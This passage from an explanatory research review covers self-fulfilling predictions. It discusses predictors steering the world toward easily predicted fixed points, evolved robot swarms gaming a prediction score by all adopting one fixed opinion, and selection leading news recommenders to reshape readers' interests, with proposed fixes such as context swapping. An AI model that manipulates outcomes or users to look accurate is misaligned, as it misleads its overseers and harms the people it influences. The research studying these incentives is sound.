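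Demski added that a predictor and its users can reach a fixed point without either searching for it. Suppose someone often uses the machine to predict what they will do next, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its predictions become even better suggestions. Another commenter gave a mathematical example. A machine outputs "A" or "B" at random, in proportion to the probability it assigns to each. When it outputs "A", A follows 99 percent of the time, and when it outputs "B", B always follows. If it outputs "B" with probability b, then B happens with probability b + 0.01(1 − b), which is slightly more than b. The machine raises its estimate to match and ends up always outputting "B", although nothing in its training rewarded influence.

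Maxwell accepted some of this in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, which describes several routes to a fixed point that require no self-awareness. The simplest is repeated use: people keep asking the same question, each forecast accounts for the reaction to the last one, and eventually the answer stops changing. A predictor might also treat some other machine as always right, and would then revise its picture of the future until that machine's forecast matched what followed. The post suggests asking the predictor what would happen if everyone ignored its prediction, an idea related to counterfactual scoring.

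*Predictors as Agents* made the stronger claim that a powerful predictor facing several fixed points would choose the one on which it scored best, and so steer the world towards whatever was easiest to predict. The post later retracted this argument as wrong for models that learn to match the distribution of what they see. If such a model gives one fixed point a weight of 70 percent and another 30 percent, the world produces them in about those proportions, so training does not shift weight towards the easier one. The retraction does not cover selection by realised score, which would still favour the easier fixed point.

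Writers also use "self-fulfilling" for a different effect, in which training text about misbehaving AI influences how a model behaves. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, an index of posts on the subject, lists two examples from 2025, including "Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking". In this effect, the model learns from what others have written and is not scored on whether its own forecasts come true.

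### What accuracy tests can detect

A designer can catch the false statements in the worked example by comparing forecasts with outcomes, because the agent says the event is certain and it happens only 90 percent of the time. An agent that moves the world from one fixed point to another passes this check, because its forecasts are accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data, yet whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient test of the relevant kind can tell them apart. The paper relates this property to stability, since a stable predictor looks optimal on the data that results from its own predictions. To detect the influence, the designer needs to know what would have happened after a different prediction.

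Influence also makes it harder to generalise from a sample. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose developers learn from existing users to predict how new ones will behave, when both groups may react to the predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the app's accuracy on existing users overstates its accuracy on new ones. They prove bounds on how far performance can fall between the two groups, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They also find that retraining on data the predictions have distorted can improve these bounds. For an evolved predictor, the corresponding risk is that its record comes entirely from surroundings it has helped to shape, and is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

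## Experiments with robot swarms evolved to predict their own sensors

A robot can make its own predictions come true by moving, while a forecaster that can only state a probability depends on other people to do that. The roboticists Heiko Hamann and Tanja Katharina Kaiser have evolved swarms of simulated and real robots that are scored only on how well they predict their own next sensor readings. They call the method "minimize surprise", where surprise means prediction error.

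### One score for two networks

Each robot has two small neural networks. The actor receives the current sensor readings and the robot's last action, and chooses the next action. The predictor receives the same readings and the action just chosen, and forecasts the next reading of every sensor. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, use the fitness function

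F = (1 / TNR) × Σ (1 − |p − s|)

where p is the prediction for one sensor of one robot at one time step and s is what that sensor then reads. The sum runs over T time steps, N robots and R sensors, so F is the mean of one minus the absolute error, and a perfect score is 1. When readings and predictions can only be 0 or 1, F is simply the share of correct predictions.

Actions don't appear in the formula, but selection still acts on the actor because each genome holds the weights of both networks, and the algorithm copies or discards them together. All robots in a trial also share one genome, so each genome is tested in a separate world among copies of itself. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect for three actors, each paired with a predictor that always gives the same answer. The sensors in this example report whether nearby cells are occupied.

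| Actor | Nearby cells occupied | Score if predictor says "empty" | Score if predictor says "occupied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatters | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wanders | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gathers | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Actors that gather have the advantage when the predictor always predicts "occupied", and actors that scatter have it when the prediction is always "empty". An actor that wanders is never the best, because no constant prediction stays accurate for it.

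Kaiser (2022), in *The Predicting Swarm*, points out that ordinary supervised learning could train the predictor network, because the next sensor reading provides the correct answer. It could not train the actor network, because nobody has specified what the swarm should do. Evolution can train both networks together using only a score for the pair.

The actor never receives the predictor's output, so an evolved swarm would behave the same way without its predictors. A prediction therefore can't bring about its own outcome during a robot's life in the way that a newspaper's forecast of a bank run can cause one. It can do so only over generations, by influencing which actors the algorithm copies.

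### Crowding and accuracy on a ring

The first experiment, in Hamann's *Evolving Prediction Machines* (2014), put 20 agents on a ring, where they could keep going or turn round but could not stop. Each agent had four sensors, two on each side, that detected whether any other agent was within a certain range. Hamann varied the length of the ring from 5 to 50 and ran evolution 200 times at each length, with 30 generations per run.

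Predictions were most accurate on the most and least crowded rings. Out of a maximum of 4, the median best score was 3.68 (about 92 percent correct) on the shortest ring, 3.33 (83 percent) at length 25 and 3.64 (91 percent) on the longest. On a crowded ring most sensors detect a neighbour nearly all the time, and on an empty one they detect nothing, so a constant forecast does well in both cases. At medium density the readings keep changing, which makes them harder to predict.

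Nobody had specified how the swarms should behave, but they evolved four recognisable kinds of behaviour: bunching up, spreading out, moving together and moving independently. The robots were not allowed to stop, but some swarms reversed so often that they stayed where they were.

A successor, *Evolving Collective Behaviors With Diverse But Predictable Sensor States* (2015), changed the score to discourage this sort of stillness. It calculated the share of correct predictions for each combination of sensor readings the swarm encountered, then added the shares. A swarm that stays in one combination and predicts it perfectly earns 1, while a swarm that visits ten and is right 70 percent of the time in each earns 7. The new score produced a more even spread of behaviours than accuracy alone, though still far from a uniform one. Kaiser notes that the score doesn't extend easily to sensors with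 continuous readings, which have infinitely many combinations.

### Patterns on a grid

Kaiser and Hamann moved to a square grid whose opposite edges join. It held 100 agents, at most one per cell, and at each step an agent could move forward one cell or turn by 90 degrees. Each agent had 14 sensors that detected which of the surrounding cells were occupied. Kaiser and Hamann tried every grid size from 11 × 11 to 30 × 30, with 50 evolutionary runs per size and 100 generations per run. Each genome had ten trials, and its fitness was its worst result.

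The median best fitness ranged from 0.71 on the 15 × 15 grid to 0.93 on the 29 × 29 grid. If the agents were placed at random, a given neighbouring cell would be occupied 44 percent of the time on the smaller grid and 12 percent on the larger. Always predicting "empty" would then score about 0.56 and 0.88. Evolution therefore added about 15 percentage points on the 15 × 15 grid and only 5 on the 29 × 29 grid, despite the higher score there.

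The swarms settled into repetitive patterns that made the readings easy to predict. In a line, the agents face along it and the two at the ends face inwards, so every agent keeps trying to drive forward and none can move. In other patterns, such as regular lattices, the agents stay in place by turning on the spot forever. Crowded grids mostly produced clumps, and sparse ones produced pairs, lines and scattered agents. The 16 × 16 grid had the greatest variety, with seven of the nine patterns that Kaiser and Hamann distinguish. They had expected few interesting results at extreme densities. In an earlier paper, *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise* (2019), they explain that robots at such densities could score highly by rotating on the spot and predicting that every neighbouring cell was occupied, or that none was. They chose intermediate densities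 for that study to avoid this.

The patterns were more than an accident of where agents came to rest. When Kaiser and Hamann moved 12 agents to random places in one swarm that had formed lines, the share of agents in lines fell from 82 to 48 percent. After another 500 steps, it averaged 84 percent over 20 repeats.

To find out what evolution had contributed, Kaiser and Hamann compared the evolved pairs of networks with random ones. For each grid size, they generated 50 random pairs without selection. They also generated 5,000 random pairs, as many as one evolutionary run evaluates, and kept the best predictor, repeating this process 50 times. The evolved pairs had the highest fitness on every grid, but their patterns differed significantly from those of the best random pairs on only two of the 20 grid sizes. The patterns of the best random pairs differed from those of the unselected pairs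 on 17 sizes.

A single round of choosing the best predictor changed how swarms behaved, which supports the claim that scoring agents on their predictions also selects for how they act. Further generations mattered most for patterns that need exact positions. Lines, pairs and squares were more common after evolution than in either random set, and on the sparser grids more of the agents took part in the main pattern.

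### Fixing the predictions

Predictions can match sensor readings at the end of a run because the predictor adapted or because the actor did. In the table of three actors, a predictor adapts by changing its column and an actor by changing its row, and both changes lead to the same high scores. Mutation alters both networks in every generation, and the score applies only to the pair. For this reason, Kaiser and Hamann say it is generally difficult to tell whether behaviour adapts to predictions or predictions to behaviour.

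They could test one direction by fixing some of the predictions. In the first version, they fixed the predictions for the two cells in front of the agent and the two behind it at "occupied", while the predictor still forecast the other ten. On the 20 × 20 grid, swarms formed lines in 90 percent of the 50 runs, 65 percentage points more than with free predictions. They formed clusters in another 8 percent and pairs in 2 percent. No swarms were scattered, though scattered swarms had been common on this grid.

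The comparison is flawed because Kaiser and Hamann also raised the mutation rate on this grid, from 0.1 to 0.3, so that fitness would converge. On the 15 × 15 grid, where they did not change the rate, the share of lines rose by 16 percentage points to 36 percent. Clumps made up the rest, since a clump also fills the cells in front and behind. According to Kaiser, the overall mix of patterns on the smaller grid did not differ significantly from the mix with free predictions.

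The second version shows more clearly that the swarms' behaviour made the predictions come true. Kaiser and Hamann fixed the predictions at "occupied" for the four cells and "empty" for the other ten, and removed the predictor because it was no longer needed. Lines formed in every run on both grids. On the 20 × 20 grid, agents standing at random would match these predictions about 61 percent of the time, while the evolved swarms reached a median of 88 percent. All of the gain must have come from behaviour, because nothing else could change.

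Kaiser also reports a test in which all 14 forecasts were fixed at "occupied". This is a poor forecast to begin with, because only a quarter of the cells on the 20 × 20 grid hold an agent. But the swarms gathered into clumps in every run, and the forecast came true 63 percent of the time.

Swarms can therefore evolve to make a given prediction true. The tests don't measure how much this happens when the predictor can also change, and in that case the fitness function doesn't reward a swarm for choosing a forecast that is hard to fulfil. Few swarms on the 20 × 20 grid formed clumps on their own. Kaiser and Hamann describe fixed predictions as a special kind of task-specific fitness function, which seems right, because a forecast that can't be revised acts as a target.

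In a further experiment, Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise*, added blocks that the robots could push and sensors for detecting them. When the predictions were free to evolve, robots moved blocks in 7 to 14 of 20 runs in most settings, and in the remaining runs they mostly turned on the spot. When the predictions were fixed so that a pair or a cluster of blocks was always expected ahead, the robots moved blocks in every run.

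In a third variant in the same paper, all forecasts were fixed at "empty". These swarms had a higher median score than the swarms that were free to predict in all six combinations of robot count, block count and grid size, so a constant forecast would have worked better for the free swarms than the predictors they evolved. With 50 robots and 50 blocks, for example, the fixed swarms scored 0.907 and the free swarms 0.866.

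### Noise and real robots

In *World Models*, adding randomness to a learned game made an exploit unreliable, which helped useful behaviour to evolve. Randomness had nearly the opposite effect in the swarms. Kaiser and Hamann flipped each sensor reading with a probability of 5, 10 or 15 percent, and ran evolution 20 times at each level. The table shows the patterns on the 20 × 20 grid.

| | No readings flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 15% flipped |
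|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in scattered agents | 40% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Runs ending in pairs | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs ending in lines | 22.5% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs ending in clusters | 10% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Median best fitness | 0.805 | 0.768 | 0.725 | 0.699 |

When agents form a line, one false sensor reading can make an agent turn and immediately break the line, but the same error has little effect on a scattered swarm. Kaiser and Hamann count the result as robustness because evolution adapted by selecting patterns that withstand errors, though this selection also removed the more intricate patterns.

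Kaiser and Hamann used the Thymio II, a small two-wheeled robot with noisy sensors. In a realistic simulation of ten of these robots, the median best fitness reached at least 0.88 after evolution, compared with at most 0.58 for random networks. Most of the evolved swarms stood still or circled on the spot, while the random ones behaved in more varied ways. Many of the stationary robots stood still because of a safety rule that halted any robot close to another one or to the edge of the arena. Standing still kept their sensor readings constant.

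In the hardware trials, four robots shared an arena scattered with small wooden cubes. A fifth robot outside the arena ran the evolutionary algorithm and sent out a new genome about every ten seconds. Each run tested 350 genomes in about 65 minutes. Connection errors ended one of the five runs early. In the other four, the median best fitness reached 0.91. Three of these swarms ended up driving in circles and one drove backwards.

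The circling robots had pushed the cubes out of their way early in the run. After that, their force sensors registered almost nothing, so predicting almost nothing was correct. The robots had made their surroundings easier to predict, although no network had represented that as an aim. Four runs are too few to say how often this would happen, but most of the simulated runs also ended in circling.

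### The dark-room problem

Circling in a cleared space resembles the behavior described in the dark-room problem. An agent whose only aim is to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. The problem arose as an objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which loosely inspired Hamann's method. In its simplest form, the principle is that organisms constantly reduce the difference between what they sense and what they predict, either by improving their predictions or by acting to change what they sense. But animals don't spend their lives in dark rooms. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must serve some purpose besides reducing surprise.

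Defenders of the principle reply that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, co-written by Friston, distinguishes how uncertain an agent's states are in themselves from how uncertain they are given the agent's model of the world. Natural selection and experience have built expectations into that model, such as not being hungry or thirsty. Being locked in a dark room would soon violate several of these expectations, so a person would find the room very surprising relative to their model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find it surprising.

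The reply works only if the agent can't give up its expectations. An animal that came to expect starvation would no longer be surprised by it, but it would die and leave no offspring. In this account, selection for survival keeps the expectations in place, and reducing surprise then serves survival. The swarms with free predictions have no such constraint. Their predictors start out random and evolve together with the actors, so a lineage can come to predict darkness correctly. Fixing the predictions supplies the constraint, and swarms with fixed predictions did work to make their surroundings match.

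Kaiser and Hamann also reply that robots in a swarm are part of one another's surroundings, which can create more activity than a single robot would find in a static room. The results support this at medium densities on the grid, where agents have to organise themselves before they can rest, though they do rest afterwards.

Agents that can run out of power do not always evolve to recharge. Kaiser gave five simulated agents batteries that lasted 2,000 steps of a 3,000-step trial, and a lamp where they could recharge in an area full of obstacles. In most settings the score combined accuracy with a penalty for readings that stayed the same too long. Most swarms found the lamp, but in five of these 50 runs they failed to recharge, usually because they circled in the open part of the arena until their batteries were empty. Four of the five failures occurred in the ten runs of one setting, in which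 the area near the lamp could also drain a battery without warning. An agent scores nothing once its battery is empty, so a swarm that fails to recharge can score at most two thirds of the maximum. The median best score in that setting was 0.69, so running out of power in a predictable place lowered a swarm's score very little compared with the alternatives evolution had found.

### When staying predictable keeps an agent alive

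Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, studied other worlds, in which an agent that does nothing soon meets many surprises. They used reinforcement learning, not evolution. Their agent keeps a running statistical model of the states it has been in since the start of the episode. Its reward at each step is log p(s), where p(s) is the probability the model gives to the new state s, so familiar states give a higher reward than strange ones. The agent also receives the model's current parameters as input, so it can learn to act in ways that will make later states familiar.

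In Tetris, pieces keep falling and pile up into new arrangements unless the player clears rows. An agent trained only to avoid surprise learned to play almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained directly not to lose. In Take Cover, a game from *World Models*, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents that sought novelty did worse in all of these worlds, and some humanoids jumped off the cliff because falling gave them many new experiences.

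Berseth and colleagues chose the worlds because they were unstable, with disruptive things happening whatever the agent did. To measure the instability, they compared how varied an agent's states were when it acted at random, when it sought novelty and when it avoided surprise. In their worlds, avoiding surprise greatly reduced the variety, while seeking novelty added little. Most Atari games lacked this gap, and the researchers expected the method to do poorly there. They say an agent in a static world can easily keep its states the same.

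An agent sometimes has to move to find predictable surroundings. One of the worlds was a haunted house with a safe room behind doors whose positions changed in every episode. An agent could learn to search for the doors, accepting more surprise at first in return for much less later. It found this strategy only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploring.

Their method can also use expectations supplied from outside. When they started the Tetris agent's model with pictures of a box or a checkerboard, the agent stacked its pieces into something similar. This resembles the fixed forecasts in the swarms, and it shows that choosing what an agent expects can serve as a task-specific reward.

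The agents survived because losing in these games leads to unfamiliar states, such as a full Tetris board or an exploding fireball. Kaiser's circling agents, by contrast, ran out of power in surroundings that hardly changed. Survival and predictability coincide only in some worlds, so a designer has to know whether they do before using one to measure the other.

### Whether the swarms gamed their score

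Hamann and Kaiser rewarded accurate prediction to get varied swarm behaviours that nobody had specified, not to get good forecasters. Swarms that made their world predictable by forming lines and lattices were therefore doing what they hoped, and it would be wrong to call this specification gaming. The behaviours were varied on the grid but much less so on the realistic robots, where rewarding accuracy did not serve their purpose very well.

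A designer who used the same score to evolve knowledge of the world would have been misled. Kaiser and Hamann ran the best pairs from the 16 × 16 grid on grids of other sizes, which changed the crowding but not the rules of movement. These pairs predicted significantly less well than pairs evolved for each size, except on grids of 14 to 17 cells a side. Much of what the predictors had acquired was specific to the surroundings their own swarm had produced during evolution.

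The swarms did game the score in one experiment, where the task had a correct answer. Kaiser placed 20 simulated robots on a floor of black and white tiles, and the swarm had to agree on which colour was more common. The actor chose the robot's opinion, rather than steering it, after the robot had sensed the floor and received messages from its neighbours. The predictor forecast the share of neighbours who favoured white, the number of messages the robot would receive, and the colour of the floor beneath it.

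The swarms reached a median prediction accuracy of 81 percent and always came to an agreement, after 42 seconds on average. They agreed on the right colour in exactly half of the trials, because each evolved swarm always chose the same colour regardless of the floor. Once every robot held the same fixed opinion, each could easily predict its neighbours' opinions. Kaiser had tried to prevent this by testing every genome on three floors and on the same three with the colours swapped. That didn't help, because the score didn't depend on whether the swarm chose the right colour.

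Kaiser then multiplied the score by

λ + (1 − λ)/2

where λ is the share of robots that hold the correct opinion at the end. If all of them are wrong, the score is halved. A genome's fitness was its worst result in six trials, so always choosing black no longer paid. On the same floors, where the commoner colour covered 66 percent of the tiles, swarms now agreed on the right colour in 73 percent of trials and reached no agreement in the rest. On an easier floor, with 80 percent of one colour, they were always right.

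The penalty requires someone to know the correct colour while the swarm is evolving. The evolved robots can then work without that knowledge, even on harder floors than those they evolved on. Kaiser took one typical pair evolved on the 66 percent floors and tested it on floors where the more common colour covered only 55 percent. The swarm reached the right answer in 88 percent of 1,000 runs. Two standard hand-written rules, copying a random neighbour and following the local majority, each succeeded in about 60 percent.

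## Experiments in which selection among learners rewards changing the data

In Kaiser's swarms, evolution set every weight in every network. Engineers more often train networks by gradient descent, and some add selection among many learners. In theory, selection can reward a learner for influencing outcomes even where gradient descent does not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested training that combines the two.

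A distributional shift is a change over time in the data a learner receives. It is auto-induced if the learner's own predictions or actions cause it. A crash-prediction program trained in summer will receive data from snowy roads in winter whatever it does, so that shift is not auto-induced. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can change who its readers are by driving away those it predicts badly (covariate shift), or it can change what a given reader wants to click on (concept shift). Either change can raise its accuracy without making it better at predicting the readers it started with.

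Krueger and colleagues consider this a form of cheating when a news recommender does it, but they don't think all auto-induced shift is bad. A collision warning system, for example, is meant to make drivers brake and so prevent the collision it predicts. They presented an earlier version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a workshop in 2019, shortly before the closely related framework of performative prediction appeared.

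### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

The news recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. If it learns only from its current error, it gets no information about how its recommendations changed the readership, so the incentive may stay hidden. Selection that compares whole recommenders some time later may reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not act on the incentive, because working out which articles drive people away may be too hard or because there are easier ways to improve.

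Whether an incentive is hidden depends on what a learner would do with unlimited training. Good behaviour in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is hidden, because the learner may have been too small to find a way to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues built two environments so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive that training revealed. They call these unit tests, a programmer's term for small checks on one part of a program. A learner fails if it gives up some of its present score to make its later data easier.

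### Population-based training

The form of selection they tested most is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, developed at DeepMind. Gradient descent sets a network's weights, but an engineer has to choose other settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Population-based training searches for good settings while the networks are learning:

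1. Start many networks with different random weights and settings.
2. Train each one by gradient descent for a fixed interval.
3. Score each network on the measure the engineer cares about, which may differ from the one that gradient descent follows.
4. Replace each network in the worst 20 percent with a copy of one from the best 20 percent, including its weights and settings.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random, and resume training.

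On a set of three-dimensional navigation and puzzle games, a population of 40 learners using this method reached 106 percent of human performance, compared with 93 percent when the same number of learners kept their initial random settings. Jaderberg and colleagues note that when a learner gets lucky while exploring, other learners soon copy it and benefit too.

Krueger and colleagues consider the copying of weights the important step in population-based training. Many methods for tuning settings can influence a network's behaviour only through those settings. Population-based training copies the behaviour along with the weights, so it can favour a network that has begun to change its own data even if none of its settings caused it to do so.

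### A forecast that makes the next one easier

The prediction test gives the learner no inputs. At every step the learner forecasts two targets, which the environment then draws from normal distributions with a mean of 0. The steady target always has a variance of 1. The switchable target normally has a variance of σ², but the target is exactly 0 if the learner's previous forecast for the steady target was above 0.5. The learner's loss is its squared error.

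The best forecast for any single step is 0 for both targets, because both have a mean of 0. A forecast of p for the steady target has an expected squared error of 1 + p². The table compares an honest forecast with an exaggerated one, each repeated at every step, for σ² = 1.

| Forecast for steady target | Expected error on steady target | Expected error on switchable target | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
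| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.51 | 1.26 | 0 | 1.26 |

Exaggerating adds about a quarter to the current error and removes σ² from the next error, so it reduces long-run error whenever σ² is larger than about a quarter. Gradient descent treats each target as fixed, so it moves the forecast back towards 0.

Learners trained by gradient descent alone passed the test, but they often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with a large population. Selection used only the loss at the last step of each interval, and that loss was lower for any learner that had exaggerated its forecast one step earlier. Random noise in the targets presumably pushed some forecasts above 0.5, and selection then copied those learners faster than gradient descent could correct them.

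### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the reinforcement learning test, the other player is the learner itself one step earlier, so its reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
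| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating also raises the next reward by 1, whatever the learner does next. A learner that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Alternating between the two averages −1/4.

Each learner consisted of a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, and it received no information about its last action. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. They made the learner myopic by giving future rewards a weight of zero. Its designer wants it to defect and counts cooperation as a failure, because its objective does not reward changing its own future data.

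The learners often settled on cooperation under population-based training, although each learner's own training still counted only the present reward. Without selection, they almost never did. Cooperation was more common in larger populations (the sizes compared were 10, 100 and 1,000) and when selection acted at shorter intervals. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for selection to copy, and short intervals give selection more chances to act and leave REINFORCE less time to push the copies back towards defection.

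### Why selection on a single reward can favour cooperation

Learners may cooperate partly because selection depends on rewards over a longer period than the learner considers. When selection acts only after many steps, the benefits of earlier cooperation have had time to arrive. There must be another cause too, because learners also cooperated when the interval was one step and selection used a single reward.

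Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so its present reward tends to be higher. A short calculation supports this. If a learner cooperates with probability c at every step, then

expected reward = c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2

The first c is the bonus for having cooperated last time, and c/2 is the penalty for cooperating now. REINFORCE adjusts the present action after the last one has already happened, so it can't change the bonus. Cooperating more only increases the penalty, so REINFORCE lowers c. Selection compares learners whose last actions also differed. A learner with c = 0.9 averages a reward of −0.05, and one with c = 0.1 averages −0.45, so selection favours the more cooperative one. Both processes use the same reward from the same step, but its slope in c is −1/2 for REINFORCE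 and +1/2 for selection.

To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues tried algorithms with only one of the two properties. They replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer horizon was responsible. The experiment also showed that the problem can arise without copying and replacing learners.

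### Q-learning without any selection

To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer layer and used Q-learning, which here estimated the value of each action as the average of the rewards that had followed it. The agent explored at random a tenth of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. Future rewards again had a weight of zero.

If the agent's last action had nothing to do with its present one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually takes the same action usually repeats its last one. When it defects, it has mostly just defected and gets −1/2, and when it cooperates, it has mostly just cooperated and gets 0. Cooperation can therefore look as good as defection on average.

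In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plot in the main text, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Across all 30 runs, ten agents mostly cooperated and 20 learned to defect. Each of these agents started as if it had just cooperated, with an invented memory of defecting and receiving −1/2. Without such a start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a method that looks myopic can fail, but the rate of one in three applies only to agents started this way.

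The cooperative agents never settled permanently on cooperating. While an agent cooperates, an occasional exploratory defection earns 1/2 and raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly, earns −1/2 each time, and eventually returns to cooperating. In these runs, both estimates stayed close to −0.07.

That figure fits the observed behaviour well. Cooperating earns either 0 or −1, so an average of −0.07 means 7 percent of cooperative steps followed a defection. Defecting earns 1/2 or −1/2, so the same average means 43 percent of defections followed cooperation. Over a long run, the agent must switch equally often in each direction, so it must cooperate 86 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps and the cooperation continued, although they have not proved it would last forever.

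Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) provide some theory for this result in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They study environments in which rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second, transparent one. In their version, taking only the opaque box gives a reward of 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both boxes gives 15 if the opaque box is full and 5 if it is empty. These are the rewards in the prisoner's dilemma test after adding 1 to each and multiplying by 10, and in that test the agent's previous action takes the place of the prediction.

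Bell and colleagues consider agents that estimate the value of each action, explore less and less often without ever stopping, and end up with accurate estimates. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, every action in it must be the best available to an agent known to follow that policy. Constant cooperation fails this condition, because a single defection would earn 1/2. The theorem doesn't apply to the cooperative agents, because they kept exploring at a fixed rate and never settled on a policy.

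Researchers in the two programmes want opposite things from such agents. Bell and colleagues treat taking one box as the optimal policy, and a learner that can't find it as deficient. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements agents for such problems. Krueger and colleagues want a learner that does not pursue the larger long-term reward. An algorithm that does better by one programme's standards may therefore be more likely to fail the other's test.

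### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and after every step each learner moves to the next copy. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the learner that takes its place. In the earlier formula, the bonus now depends on how often some other learner cooperates, and the learner's own cooperation only lowers its reward. Selection compares learners with one another, so raising a rival's reward is a further disadvantage. If there are more learners than steps in the interval, selection acts before any learner returns to an environment it has influenced.

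Extending an example from the paper's appendix shows the effect. Five learners all cooperate and earn 0, and there is no gradient learning. After every step, the program replaces the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest. One learner then switches to defection and earns 1/2, the highest score, so the program copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the copy also earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2.

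Krueger and colleagues describe what follows as a repeating cycle. But if we keep applying the reward table, both defectors soon earn −1/2, and the program replaces them with cooperators. With context swapping, each defector keeps entering environments that others left in a good state, and the cooperators that enter the environments it leaves earn less. The table shows the number of defectors at each step, assuming that the first copy replaces the learner whose environment the original defector enters next.

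| Step | Defectors if learners stay in place | Defectors with context swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 |

Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level without selection, and every Q-learning agent defected. But in populations of ten with an interval of one step, the learners still cooperated as much as 20 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this, but kinship may be part of the reason. In a fixed rotation, each learner always takes over from the same neighbour. If that neighbour is a copy of it, cooperation benefits its own line. Copies are more likely to end up next to each other among ten learners than among a thousand. Chance also has more influence in a small population.

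### The simulated news recommender

The unit tests contain almost nothing except the incentive, so Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service to see whether selection would have a similar effect in a less artificial setting. The simulation has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives and the recommender, a small neural network, chooses an article type to show at the top of the page. The reader then clicks on an article according to their interests, and the network learns by gradient descent to predict the click.

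Each recommendation makes the reader's type more loyal to the service, by 0.03 times the type's interest in the top article, and more loyal types visit more often. It also raises the type's interest in the topic shown by 0.003, after which the program rescales the type's interests so that a gain in one topic reduces the others. The increase in interest is based on psychological evidence that repeated exposure makes a claim seem more credible. Krueger and colleagues call the whole model "an extremely crude representation of reality".

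The rules produce drift whatever the recommender's objective. A type that has visited 100 times, with its interest fully concentrated on the topic it was shown, gains 3 in loyalty. This makes it about 20 times as likely to visit as an otherwise equal type that has never visited. After a few hundred steps, a single type usually accounted for nearly all the visits. The experiment can therefore show only whether selection adds to the drift.

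Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Each trial had 20 recommenders, each with its own readers. In the trials with population-based training, they selected networks for accuracy every ten steps and copied them without changing any settings. Selection made the recommenders more accurate and helped them learn faster. It also made the readership and the readers' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall.

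The extra drift could be a side effect of greater accuracy. A recommender that accurately predicts what a reader likes will keep showing the same topic, which strengthens that interest. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below about 60 percent accuracy, the recommenders under selection caused less drift than the others, and above it they caused more. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

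This comparison only partly separates the two explanations. Accuracy partly results from drift, since readers with the same taste are easy to predict. The figures also pool every learner and time step, so recommenders with equal accuracy may have been at different stages of training. The pattern did hold for other rates of change, provided that the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

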